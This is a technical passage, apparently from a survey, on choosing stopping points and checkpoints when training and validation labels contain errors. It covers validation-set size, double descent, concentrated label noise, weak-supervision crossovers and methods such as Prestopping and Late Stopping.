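The wrong labels don't shrink the chance variation to match. When a developer scores two checkpoints on the same examples, only those on which their predictions differ affect the comparison. With two classes, one of the two predictions must match the label, whether the label is right or wrong. The chance variation therefore depends almost entirely on how often the checkpoints disagree. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of examples, detecting a difference 0.4 times as large takes about

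$$\frac{1}{0.4^2} \approx 6$$

times as many. If the checkpoints disagree on 5% of examples, the three-point fall equals two standard errors with about 220 correct labels or 1,400 noisy ones.

For two classes the general multiplier is $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which is 2.8 at an error rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. With more classes, a wrong label may match neither prediction, which removes some of the variation. If one of the two predictions is right whenever they differ, the multiplier under uniform noise is

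$$\frac{1-\eta+\eta/(c-1)}{\left(1-c\eta/(c-1)\right)^2}.$$

Dividing the size of a validation set by this multiplier gives the number of correct labels that would be about as useful for comparing checkpoints. The table shows this number for Zhu and colleagues' validation sets of 12,000 AG-News articles and 3,754 IMDB reviews. The last column shows how many percentage points of test accuracy they lost by choosing BERT's checkpoint with noisy instead of correct validation labels, with the standard deviation over five runs.

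| Dataset and error rate | Multiplier | Equivalent correct labels | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 40% uniform | 3.4 | about 3,600 | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| AG-News, 60% uniform | 15 | 800 | 0.56 ± 0.50 |
| AG-News, 70% uniform | 120 | 100 | 1.96 ± 0.97 |
| IMDB, 20% flipped | 2.8 | about 1,350 | 0.14 ± 0.19 |
| IMDB, 40% flipped | 25 | 150 | 1.71 ± 2.05 |
| IMDB, 45% flipped | 100 | about 40 | 1.76 ± 2.79 |

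The loss was small when the noisy labels were equivalent to more than 1,000 correct ones, and nearly two points when they were equivalent to 150 or fewer. We would expect this pattern if sampling error caused most of the loss. The two larger IMDB figures are uncertain because both are less than two standard errors from zero.

Single-flip noise on AG-News led to a similar pattern. Using noisy instead of correct validation labels to choose when to stop lost 0.06 points at 20% errors, 0.29 at 40% and 2.00 at 45%. At 45%, stopping early with the noisy labels still gained 24 points over the final model.

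Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about small validation sets. They calculate that with 1,000 noisy examples, there is a 99% chance that the measured noisy accuracy is at most 4.8 points too high, and they conclude that such a set is reliable for choosing models. But with two classes and 30% errors, 4.8 points of noisy accuracy correspond to 12 points of clean accuracy. Their bound also applies to a single model chosen in advance, whereas early stopping picks the highest of many scores, which is likely to be high partly by luck. Scoring all checkpoints on the same examples makes the comparison more precise than the bound suggests, but 1,000 noisy labels may still be too few to distinguish checkpoints with similar accuracy.

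When validation labels contain errors, patience should also be longer than with correct labels, and any required minimum improvement should be smaller. At 30% errors, a real gain of half a point per epoch raises accuracy on the noisy labels by only 0.2 points, and random variation can hide it for several evaluations. Such hidden gains may be why stopping on noisy validation labels scored four points below stopping on clean ones in Toner and Storkey's experiment on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, even though an unlimited validation set would have ranked the checkpoints correctly.

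Toner and Storkey recommend noisy stopping only where there are enough noisy examples for both training and a large validation set.

### Stopping before a late improvement

Early stopping usually helped, but not with class-dependent errors on CIFAR-10. Toner and Storkey labelled 40% of the trucks "automobile" and 40% of the birds "aeroplane", and mislabelled 40% of three other classes in the same way, so about 20% of all labels were wrong. Training without stopping gave the best average accuracy with all six loss functions. Stopping based on noisy validation labels scored between 0.2 and 9.9 points lower, and stopping based on clean ones scored between 0.2 and 7.9 points lower.

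Wrong validation labels can't be the main cause, because using correct ones did not help. If the runs with correct validation labels had continued to the end, the final model would have been one of the candidates, and selection based on those labels would have been very unlikely to favor a checkpoint several points worse. More likely, training often stopped because ten epochs had passed without a new best score, before a later improvement could occur.

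One possible cause is epoch-wise double descent, a second fall in test error late in training. With a short patience, the run ends before this second fall. Toner and Storkey warn that at label error rates of around 5%, the second low point can be better than the first.

*When and how epochwise double descent happens* tested how label errors affect the best stopping point by training ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 10% random label errors. Without label errors, the test error kept falling. In a network of standard width, double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and falls again, began at about 2.5% label errors, and the end of training gave the lowest test error for rates up to 5%. In a wider network, the end of training was best for rates up to 7.5%. At 10%, the test error still fell a second time, but the first low point was lower, so early stopping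 gave the better result. Much narrower networks showed little or no double descent.

The class-dependent errors on CIFAR-10 affected about 20% of labels, well above this range. Double descent could still be the explanation because these errors were of a different kind, but slow and uneven learning could also result in ten epochs without a new best score.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) also found double descent on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label errors in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*. They explain it as the sum of several ordinary overfitting curves. The error from each feature falls as the model learns the useful part of that feature and rises as the model fits its noise. If the model learns some features much later than others, the total error can have two low points. In their experiment, as in the ResNet18 runs at 10%, stopping at the lowest test error was important.

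An experiment with ResNet18 supports the idea that slow learning contributes to double descent. After each stage of training, the researchers replaced the last layer's weights with an approximation of the values they would reach after unlimited training. The double descent disappeared, and with noisy labels the test error was lower than with standard training.

*Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) reports that double descent appears only if both the training and the evaluation labels contain errors. This cannot be true in general, because Heckel and Yilmaz saw it with errors added to the training set, and under uniform noise, a second fall in error measured on noisy labels implies a second fall on clean labels. The discrepancy may come from measuring loss instead of accuracy, a small evaluation set or a different kind of noise. The 2021 paper also reports that a very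 small learning rate can bring out double descent, and that a larger one can hide it without removing it.

A developer can avoid the problem by training without a patience rule, as Zhu and colleagues did, and choosing a checkpoint after the planned run. This adds little computation when fine-tuning lasts only a few epochs. The developer still has to decide how long the planned run should be, and the CIFAR-10 experiments are weak evidence on that point because they used image networks trained from scratch.

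### Validation loss and accuracy can disagree

The results on noisy validation labels concern accuracy, but many developers monitor validation loss. The best checkpoint can differ between the two because accuracy depends only on which class the model ranks first, while cross-entropy loss also depends on the model's confidence.

Suppose there are two classes. An early checkpoint gets 88% of new examples right and always gives its chosen class a probability of 80%. A later one gets 90% right and always gives its chosen class 99%. The table shows their average cross-entropy loss on correct labels and on the same labels after 30% of them are flipped at random.

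| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Loss, correct labels | Noisy accuracy | Loss, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 88% | 0.39 | 65.2% | 0.71 |
| Late | 90% | 0.47 | 66.0% | 1.57 |

The later checkpoint is more accurate on either set of labels, but its loss is higher because its few mistakes are very confident. The difference is much larger with noisy labels because the loss then also penalises confident predictions that are correct. Even a perfect classifier would have the lowest noisy loss at 70% confidence, because 70% of the labels are right. A rule based on noisy loss may therefore stop training when the model's confidence rises above 70%, even if its accuracy is still improving. If the developer cares only about accuracy, noisy accuracy is the safer measure under uniform noise.

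For models that write free text, validation loss can be misleading even without wrong labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with human demonstrations of good responses. Validation loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but the researchers trained for 16 epochs. The extra training improved both human preference ratings and the score from a reward model, which is trained to predict which response people would prefer. The researchers chose the final checkpoint by its reward-model score on the validation set.

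Validation loss measures how much probability the model gives to the exact response that one person wrote. Many other responses may be just as good, so a model can write better answers while giving that one less probability. The reward model was also an imperfect measure. In a test with five groups of labellers, reward models predicted the preferences of people outside their training group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

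The InstructGPT result does not imply that 16 epochs are safe when many demonstrations are wrong. The researchers did not test label errors, and repeated training on bad demonstrations could lead a model to memorise them. If the reward model had the same faults, its score could rise as the responses became worse.

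## How the make-up of the dataset changes the result

A single validation score can be misleading even when every validation label is correct, because it averages over groups of examples, and the model may be improving on some groups while getting worse on others. Suppose a model must sort 10,000 headlines into politics and sport, with 1,000 headlines from each of ten sources, and 800 of the labels (8%) are wrong.

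If the errors are random and spread evenly, each source has 920 correct labels and 80 wrong ones. The pull towards the right topic is $1 - 2 \times 0.08 = 0.84$ of its full strength in every source, and the model should learn the topics well before it memorises the wrong labels.

Now suppose all 800 errors are in one source, a newsletter on sports policy. Its headlines about stadium budgets and doping laws belong under politics, but a keyword rule labels them as sport. Within the newsletter, 80% of the labels are wrong, so the pull is $1 - 2 \times 0.8 = -0.6$, where the negative sign means it is towards the wrong topic. The overall error rate is still 8%, but the noise is no longer class-preserving.

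The linear model's formula for the effect of $E$ epochs also covers a pattern that only $m$ of the training examples contain. The share fitted is

$$1 - e^{-amE/b}.$$

The table again uses a learning rate of $a = 0.01$ and batches of $b = 32$, and treats the patterns as separate.

| Pattern | Examples | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General difference between topics | 10,000 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
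| The newsletter's wrong rule | 800 | 22% | 53% | 92% |
| A rare, correctly labelled topic | 50 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 14% |
| One random wrong label | 1 | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.3% |

A model trained for three epochs would memorise almost no individual labels, but it would already have learned half of the wrong rule. A real network won't follow these percentages exactly.

The average validation score may not show the problem. Here are invented accuracies for an early checkpoint and a late one that has learned the newsletter's rule completely.

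| Checkpoint | Nine good sources | Newsletter | Average, correct labels | Average, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 88% | 60% | 85.2% | 83.6% |
| Late | 94% | 20% | 86.6% | 94.6% |

Accuracy on the newsletter falls by 40 points while average accuracy on correct labels rises by 1.4. The late checkpoint has the best overall clean accuracy, but it would be a poor choice for anyone who mainly wanted to classify sports policy.

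### Concentrated errors in practice

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, made early stopping fail in image classifiers. They relabelled every landed aeroplane in CIFAR-10 as a car and left the flying ones alone, so that only 2.7% of all labels were wrong. The network learned these wrong labels at the start of training, so early stopping could not separate them from the correct ones.

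They also compared concentrated errors with other types of error at the same overall rate. Their dataset had 20 classes, each made up of five kinds of object. In the concentrated version, the errors affected only one kind in each class. For example, whales were labelled as fish instead of aquatic mammals. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training labels | Best accuracy during training | After retraining the last layer on correct labels |
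|---|---|---|
| All correct | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| 20% uniform errors | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| 20% single-flip errors | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| 20% concentrated errors | 68.5 | 81.7 |

No stopping rule could have beaten the figures in the middle column. With concentrated errors, the best accuracy was about four-fifths of the accuracy with correct labels. We would expect this if the network misclassified the affected fifth of the images and did as well on the rest as with correct labels.

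The last column suggests that the damage was mostly in the final layer. The earlier layers still represented whales and fish differently after 300 epochs, and correct labels were enough to make use of that difference.

Bai and colleagues used this in a method that trains for longer before it corrects the labels. After 80 epochs, it groups the images in each labelled class by their internal representations. It treats the largest group as correct and gives every other group the label of the class it most resembles. The method raised accuracy from 70.4% to 80.2% with 12% concentrated errors, and from 65.2% to 72.7% with 20% concentrated errors. It fails if the mislabelled images look too much like the correctly labelled ones in the same class.

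Pretraining did not help. Networks pretrained on the same images without labels quickly learned both the correct labels and the wrong ones. After a few epochs, the gap between how well they had learned each was much smaller than in networks trained from scratch, so early stopping could help less. A pretrained language model may learn a wrong label for a whole subject just as quickly.

### Rare classes and hard examples

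A model may also learn a small group slowly when all the group's labels are correct. In the linear example, the model takes about 190 epochs to fit 95% of the pattern that 50 headlines share, and by then it has fitted only 6% of each random wrong label. If only five headlines share the pattern, the model takes about 1,900 epochs, and by then it has fitted 45% of each wrong label. Stopping early enough to avoid the wrong labels would leave the rare topic mostly unlearned.

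BERT also failed to learn rare classes, but not because it fitted their examples late. Tänzer and colleagues removed all but 5 to 95 of the sentences containing place names from the CoNLL03 training set. They did the same with a second class of names, and with DNA and protein names in JNLPBA. On CoNLL03, BERT needed at least 25 examples of a class to start recognising it in new text, and its score levelled off at about 100 examples. On JNLPBA, it needed almost 50, and its score took more examples to level off.

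BERT still fitted the rare training examples well, and it tended to first fit them earlier when there were fewer of them. It had probably memorised the individual sentences without learning what place names have in common, so more epochs would not have helped. With fewer than about 25 examples, there may be no good checkpoint for the class, whatever the stopping rule.

Tänzer and colleagues got a larger improvement from a different classifier, which averaged BERT's representations of each class's examples and assigned each new word to the class with the nearest average. They also drew extra examples of the rare classes during training. With 15 sentences containing place names, their method scored 40 F1 points higher than ordinary BERT. It also raised the score from 44.1 to 48.6 on WNUT17, a dataset of unusual names, but scored 1.5 points lower than ordinary BERT on the full JNLPBA dataset.

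A method that discards high-loss examples to remove wrong labels can also discard hard examples, which tend to have high losses too. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, describe hard examples as correctly labelled examples close to the border between two classes, many of them from small subgroups. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, 40% of the labels were wrong, with errors that depended on the image. Of the 5,000 training images with the highest losses, only 42.6% were mislabelled, so choosing high-loss images was hardly better at finding errors than choosing images at random.

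### Three ways to learn more than an early checkpoint

Researchers have proposed several methods that try to avoid wrong labels without giving up so much of what the correct ones can teach.

*How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* calls its method Prestopping.

1. Train on all the examples and record the predictions after each epoch.
2. Stop at the lowest error on a small, correctly labelled validation set. If there is none, stop when the training error falls to the estimated share of wrong labels.
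3. Call an example safe if the model's most common prediction over the last ten epochs matches the given label.
4. Resume training from the stopping point on the safe examples only, and keep updating the safe set.

The last step lets the model pick up harder examples as it improves. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform errors, the safe set eventually contained more than 81% of the correct labels, and more than 99% of its labels were correct. With single-flip errors, the figures were 84% and 94%. The correct labels left out probably belonged mostly to hard examples.

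Prestopping works only if the stopped model's predictions still differ from the wrong labels. It would fail on landed aeroplanes mislabelled "car" because the network already predicts "car" for them, so the method would treat those labels as safe. DivideMix, which also selects examples by what the network learns first, had this problem in Bai and colleagues' tests, where it did well at keeping wrong labels out of its selected set in only three of the 20 classes.

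Progressive early stopping instead trains different layers for different lengths of time. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that an image network's later layers reached their best point sooner and then deteriorated more. They therefore trained the whole network for 25 epochs on CIFAR-10, froze the early layers, then reset the later layers to random values and trained them for seven epochs. Finally, they reset the output layer and trained only that layer for five epochs.

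Late Stopping, a method from Yuan and colleagues, trains well past the point where accuracy on new examples begins to fall. It measures when the model first predicts an example's given label for several epochs in a row, which usually happens later for wrong labels than for correct ones.

1. Train a new network on the current training set.
2. Stop when it has learned all but a chosen share of the examples, by this measure.
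3. Discard the examples it has not learned.
4. Repeat with a freshly initialised network until the total share discarded exceeds the estimated share of wrong labels.

Each round discards only the examples learned last, so most of the hard, correctly labelled ones stay in the training set. In the CIFAR-100 test where high loss was almost useless for finding wrong labels, 91.8% of the 5,000 images learned last were mislabelled. The method can still discard rare subgroups by mistake, and it keeps mislabelled images that resemble a common type of image in the class they were wrongly assigned.

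The table gives the main results and what each method needs. The comparisons differ, so the gains do not rank the methods.

| Method | Needed in advance | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Prestopping | Some correct validation labels, or the error rate | Test error 0.4 to 8.2 points lower than competing methods on two photograph sets with real errors |
| Progressive early stopping | Number of epochs for each part of the network | 75.9% accuracy, against 70.8% with ordinary early stopping (CIFAR-10, 50% uniform errors) |
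| Late Stopping | Error rate, and the share to discard in each round | 64.1% accuracy, against 45.7% with ordinary training (CIFAR-100, 40% uniform errors) |

All three papers tested only image classifiers, so their gains may not carry over to language models. Progressive early stopping looks the least promising for language models, because Dankers and Titov found that memorisation in fine-tuned ones often depends more on early layers than on late ones. Resetting whole blocks of layers to random values would also erase what those layers learned in pretraining. Bai and colleagues avoided this with a pretrained image network by resetting only the output layer.

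Late Stopping would need many more epochs than language models are usually fine-tuned for. A three-epoch run can hardly show whether the model learned an example early or late, although scoring the training set several times per epoch might help. Prestopping would be easier to adapt, but it too uses a history of ten epochs.

### Dataset size, repeated examples and class balance

Adding correctly labelled headlines from other sources does not change how much of the newsletter's wrong rule the linear model learns in each epoch, because each epoch still includes the same 800 mislabelled examples. But with 100,000 headlines, the model learns 96% of the general pattern in the first tenth of an epoch, and only 2.5% of the wrong rule. If a developer still trained for three epochs, the model would learn 53% of the wrong rule, even though only 0.8% of the labels were wrong.

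The effect of dataset size is hard to isolate in an experiment, because changing the size also changes either the number of updates or the number of times the model sees each label. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) fine-tuned the same model on between 5% and 100% of a training set, and added label errors in some runs. Four epochs gave 12 updates on the smallest subset and 160 on the full set, so the study also ran controls with equal numbers of updates. But at three updates per epoch, the smallest subset needs about 53 epochs to reach 160 updates, so the model sees any wrong label about 53 times instead of four.

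When a mislabelled headline has copies in the training set, the model memorises the wrong label faster. If some copies are also in the validation set, memorising that label raises the validation score. Developers can prevent the inflated score by finding duplicates before they split the data and keeping all copies of an example in the same set.

Repetition can also reduce errors if annotators label each copy independently. With five copies and a 20% chance of error on each, most of the labels are wrong only about 6% of the time.

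Unequal class sizes can concentrate even random errors under one label. Suppose 9,500 headlines are about politics and 500 are about sport, and random errors flip 8% of the labels in each class. Then 760 politics headlines are labelled sport, compared with 460 real sport headlines. Each headline still has a 92% chance of a correct label, so the noise is class-preserving, but 62% of the sport labels are wrong. A model that always answers "politics" would have 87.8% accuracy on the noisy labels, only 4.2 points below a perfect classifier.

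### Tasks that peak at different times

Many language models learn several tasks in one fine-tuning run, and the best stopping point can differ from task to task. In *mSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on a mixture of ten tasks. Validation accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on algebra problems and after 2.75 epochs on a set of science questions. Stopping the run between those points would leave the model overtrained on algebra and undertrained on the science questions.

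One method trains on all the tasks for a set period, finds the task whose validation score peaked first, and returns to the checkpoint at that peak. It then drops that task from the training data and repeats with the rest. Averaged over six models and ten tasks, accuracy rose from 61.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 63.7%. A simpler version found every task's peak in one trial run, then trained again and dropped each task at its peak. It reached 63.4%, so most of the gain came from giving each task its own stopping point.

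The simpler version is less exact because dropping one task changes how the others train. When Koh and colleagues removed the first task to peak, the best stopping points of the remaining nine moved by an average of 0.91 epochs. Some of that movement may be due to chance, since a nearly flat validation curve can peak almost anywhere. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025), which stops training on each example separately, averaged 62.5% in the same comparison.

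Koh and colleagues tested mixtures of 9,000, 18,000 and 27,000 examples but did not study label errors. The number of tasks grew along with the number of examples, so the effect of size alone is unknown. Their scores are also probably all slightly too high, because they chose each method's best checkpoint on the same validation data they used to report its accuracy. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* added label errors, but it trained on each task separately and used only one training-set size for each. Neither study shows how label errors in one task would move the best stopping point for the others.

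### Validation scores for each group

A developer who scores each source, class or task separately can see changes that the average hides. For any group whose errors may be systematic, the developer needs correct labels to score against. The late checkpoint would look perfect if the developer scored it against the newsletter's own noisy labels.

The cost is a larger validation set. If a model gets a share $p$ of a group right, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ correctly labelled examples is

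$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 90% accuracy, 1,000 examples give a standard error of about one percentage point. If they are split equally among ten sources, each source has 100 examples and a standard error of three points. Measuring every source as precisely as the original average would take 10,000 examples.

Random sampling takes many draws to collect enough examples from a small group. To collect 1,000 examples from a source that supplies 1% of the data, a developer would have to draw about 100,000 examples at random. A developer can use far fewer examples by sampling each source separately, then weighting the scores by the sources' true shares to recover the overall average.

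Far fewer labels are enough to detect a severe failure. With 50 correct labels from the newsletter, the standard errors would be about seven points for the early checkpoint and six for the late one, so a 40-point fall would be obvious. Fifty labels from each of the ten sources would total 500.

Small dips need more caution when there are ten scores, because at least one is more likely to fall by chance. If nothing has really changed and the scores vary independently, there is about a 21% chance that at least one of the ten will fall by more than two standard errors between two given checkpoints. Stopping at the first such dip would often end training too soon, so it is better to check the result on fresh examples from the group whose score fell.

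The group scores may also show that no checkpoint suits every group. A developer could choose the checkpoint that scores highest on its worst group, which is the early one in the headline example. That choice would lower the score on the nine good sources by six points and still leave 40% of the newsletter's headlines misclassified. Retraining with the newsletter relabelled or left out would remove the wrong rule and let the model train for longer on the other nine sources.

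## Using a few correct labels, or none

Fifty correct labels from each of ten sources are enough to reveal a severe failure in one of them, but a developer who pays for those 500 labels could also train on them. An example used for training is no longer a good validation example, because training on it inflates the validation score.

Correct validation labels add little if the other labels contain only uniform errors, because noisy validation labels already rank the checkpoints in the right order. For example, the method in *LiLAW* (2025), which learns how much weight to give each training example, reached 75.2% test accuracy on images with 50% uniform label noise, whether the validation labels were correct or noisy. Correct validation labels matter much more when the other labels are rule-based.

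### Choosing a checkpoint or training on the correct labels

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked whether methods for learning from rule-based labels still work without any labels known to be correct. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on eight English datasets, six for classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic or identifying how a chemical affects a protein, and two for named-entity recognition. On the classification tasks, a majority vote of the rules labelled between 55% and 81% of the test examples correctly.

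The researchers tried ordinary fine-tuning and four methods designed for noisy labels. Two of the four use validation examples during training to reweight or correct the noisy labels, and the other two train partly on the model's own confident predictions. For each method, they chose the training settings and the stopping point using correct validation labels, then again using labels from the rules. They also tried randomly chosen settings for the methods that don't need validation data.

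All five methods beat the rules when the validation labels were correct, but they barely beat them when the validation labels were rule-based, and the models chosen with rule-based labels were no better than those with random settings. The validation labels were used to choose the learning rate and other settings as well as the stopping point, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from stopping at the wrong time.

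At least some runs had a good early checkpoint. The predictions of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 100 billion words, at first matched the correct test labels more closely than the rules' labels, and only later moved towards the rules' labels. Versions pretrained on one million or ten million words tended to fit the rules' labels sooner than the correct ones. This may help explain why early stopping did so little for the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines, since a multilingual model was probably pretrained on much less text in those languages than in English.

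A handful of correct validation labels was usually enough for a method to beat the rules, and more than about 30 per class added little. But Zhu and colleagues found that it was often better to train on these examples. They compared direct training with COSINE, one of the best of the four special methods, which used the same examples only for validation. COSINE did better with fewer than five examples per class. With ten per class, direct training with LoRA did better on three of the four text-classification datasets. On the fourth, AG-News, COSINE was still about a point ahead of LoRA at 20 per class, though training small adapter layers beat COSINE. For named entities, direct training needed 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other, which had so many rule-labelled sentences that 400 equalled only 0.3% of them.

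Direct training also needed no validation set. The researchers trained for a fixed 6,000 steps. The training loss usually converged within the first 300, but the extra steps did not make the models worse on new examples.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, repeated the comparison on the six classification datasets. They picked the training settings at random and used the correct labels only for stopping, which better isolates the choice between stopping and training with those labels. The table gives their average test accuracy in per cent. "Stop" means training on rule-based labels and using the correct ones to decide when to stop, "train" means training on the correct labels alone, and "both" means "stop" followed by further training on the correct labels.

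| Dataset | 5 per class: stop | train | both | 50 per class: stop | train | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 86.3 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 84.3 | 76.7 | 91.5 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| IMDB | 81.9 | 63.0 | 79.4 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 88.9 |
| TREC (types of question) | 66.2 | 60.3 | 81.5 | 67.8 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 51.8 | 42.0 | 57.3 | 58.3 | 70.7 | 73.7 |
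| SemEval (relations in web text) | 83.6 | 74.7 | 86.8 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 91.6 |

SemEval has only about 20 correct validation examples per class, so its right-hand figures use fewer than 50. With five correct labels per class, using them to choose a stopping point gave higher accuracy on every dataset than training on them directly. With the larger number, direct training was more accurate on every dataset, by 23 points on TREC. The extra labels hardly improved the choice of stopping point, but they raised the accuracy of direct training by 11 to 31 points.

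### Harder tasks and better rules

Zhang and colleagues argue that rule-based labels looked weak in the 2023 study because its datasets were too easy. They assembled harder tasks, with more classes, very unequal class sizes or a need for expert knowledge. For each task, they looked for the crossover point, the number of correct labels at which training on those alone catches up with the better of two alternatives. Both alternatives train on rule-based labels and use the correct labels to decide when to stop, but the second then trains on the correct labels too.

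On four of the six older datasets, the crossover came below 200 correct labels. It came above 1,000 for bank customers' questions and Amazon product reviews, and above 500 for a 60-class version of voice-assistant requests. The table compares training on correct labels alone with training on rule-based labels first. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for unfair contract terms, which has F1 scores averaged equally over the classes.

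| Task | Classes | Correct labels | Per class | Correct only | Rules, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' questions | 77 | 250 | 3 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| | | 1,000 | 13 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
| Amazon product reviews | 31 | 1,451 | 47 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| | | 5,805 | 187 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Voice-assistant requests | 18 | 127 | 7 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| | | 1,016 | 56 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| Unfair contract terms | 9 | 50 | 6 | 16.5 | 34.5 |
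| | | 200 | 22 | 34.7 | 58.2 |

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2023 study counted labels per class, and the 2025 study counted them in total. The bank questions have 77 classes, so 1,000 labels are about 13 per class, which is close to the earlier finding. The Amazon crossover comes at a high number of labels even per class, but the rules' advantage there is under one point from 1,451 labels onwards.

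The studies also compared direct training with different alternatives. In the 2023 study, the rule-trained model used the correct labels only for validation, and 10 to 20 labels per class were often enough for this type of task. The 2025 study also let the rule-trained model learn from the correct labels. On ChemProt, with the same rules, it found the crossover at about 800 labels, or 80 per class. Much of the apparent value of rule-based labels therefore comes from combining them with correct ones.

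Better rules can also raise the crossover. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the ChemProt rules with help from a doctoral student in neuroscience, for example by checking the distance between the chemical and the protein in the sentence. The share of correct labels among the examples the rules covered rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover doubled to about 1,600.

The case for rules is strongest for contract terms. Over 90% of the sentences belong to one class, so a small random sample contains few examples of the others. With 200 correct labels, both approaches were about 91% accurate. Only the class-averaged score showed that the model trained on correct labels alone was missing most of the rare classes.

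These counts understate how many correct labels it takes to write the rules. The rule-writers studied 250 correctly labelled examples for the Amazon task and 24 for the contract terms, which the crossover points don't include.

### Many doubtful labels first, then a few correct ones

Training on rule-based labels before correct ones helps most when correct labels are scarce. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning was at least as good a first stage as the more elaborate methods when a second stage on correct labels followed. But with 50 correct examples per class, the first stage added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

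The second stage helps mainly through correct labels that differ from the rules' labels. When more than 70% of the correct labels agreed with the rules' labels, accuracy dropped substantially. Accuracy was highest when about 50% agreed. If a rule is right on 80% of headlines, a random sample of 50 contains only about ten that it mislabeled. A developer could look for more among the headlines where an early checkpoint's prediction differs from the rule's label, although the model will be wrong on some of those.

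In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between correct and weak labels. They set hypothetical prices of \$1 for a correct label and, in most experiments, \$0.10 for a weak one. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small language model fine-tuned on 8,000 correct labels. They trained Llama-3 8B on weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones. The table shows the best result at each budget, averaged over three yes-or-no tasks.

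| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 100% |
| \$65 | 70% | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose divide the budgets into three regimes. With very little money, buying only weak labels works best, because the model learns too little from a few dozen correct ones. With plenty of money, buying only correct labels works best. In between, a mix works best, because weak labels produce most of the improvement, after which another dollar improves the model more if it is spent on correct labels. At \$257, a 90% share of weak labels means about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so roughly half the money goes to each kind.

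Two additions improved some of these results. Putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at \$65. At \$257, buying correct labels for the examples the model was least certain about after the first stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but the developer must pause halfway through training for the labelling.

Both stages used early stopping, and the validation labels counted toward the budget. The first stage trained and validated on weak labels, and the second on correct ones. Each stage ended after four evaluations in a row without a gain of at least 0.01 over the best area under the ROC curve, and the procedure then restored the best checkpoint.

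That threshold may be too strict for the weak stage. With two equally common classes, random label errors shrink gains in this score by the same factor as gains in accuracy, so if 30% of the labels are wrong, a real gain of 0.02 appears as 0.008 and does not count as an improvement. A weak supervisor's errors are not random, so the distortion could be smaller or larger. Mallen and Belrose did not test whether early stopping helped more than training on the validation labels would have. The fixed 6,000-step runs in the 2023 study suggest that the second stage, at least, might do as well if its validation labels were used for training instead.

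The scaling tests ran without early stopping because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not allow it. On multiple-choice exam questions, neither 256 nor 1,024 correct labels reliably brought out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but both brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, the service's minimum, though other features of the service may have contributed. So for strong models on familiar tasks, it may be best to spend even a small budget entirely on correct labels.

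The 2023 experiments that introduced weak-to-strong training suggest why a first stage on weak labels can help. The researchers fitted a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that reads a model's final internal activations while the rest of the model stays unchanged. Trained on correct labels, a probe on the base model scored 72% on average over several language tasks. After the model had been through fine-tuning on weak labels, a probe trained on correct labels scored 78%. Full fine-tuning on correct labels scored 82%, so the weak labels closed

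$$\frac{78-72}{82-72} = 60\%$$

of the gap. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model's own outputs were less accurate than the probe's. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained only the last layer of an image network on correct labels. A probe has few parameters to train, so it probably needs fewer correct labels than full fine-tuning does, but these averages do not test that.

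A few correct labels can also help to estimate how unreliable each of the other labels is. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for reward models trained on good-or-bad ratings of responses. For a response $x$, let $\mu$ be the probability that a good response gets a bad rating and $\nu$ the probability of the reverse error. A second network estimates both, and it learns to do so by making the corrected ratings match the known ratings of similar responses in the small correct set. The loss for a response rated good then becomes

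$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_{\text{good}} - \mu\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

where $\ell_{\text{good}}$ and $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ are the ordinary losses for the two ratings. If both probabilities are 0.2, this is 1.33 times the first loss minus 0.33 times the second. Averaged over the random errors, it equals the loss on the correct rating.

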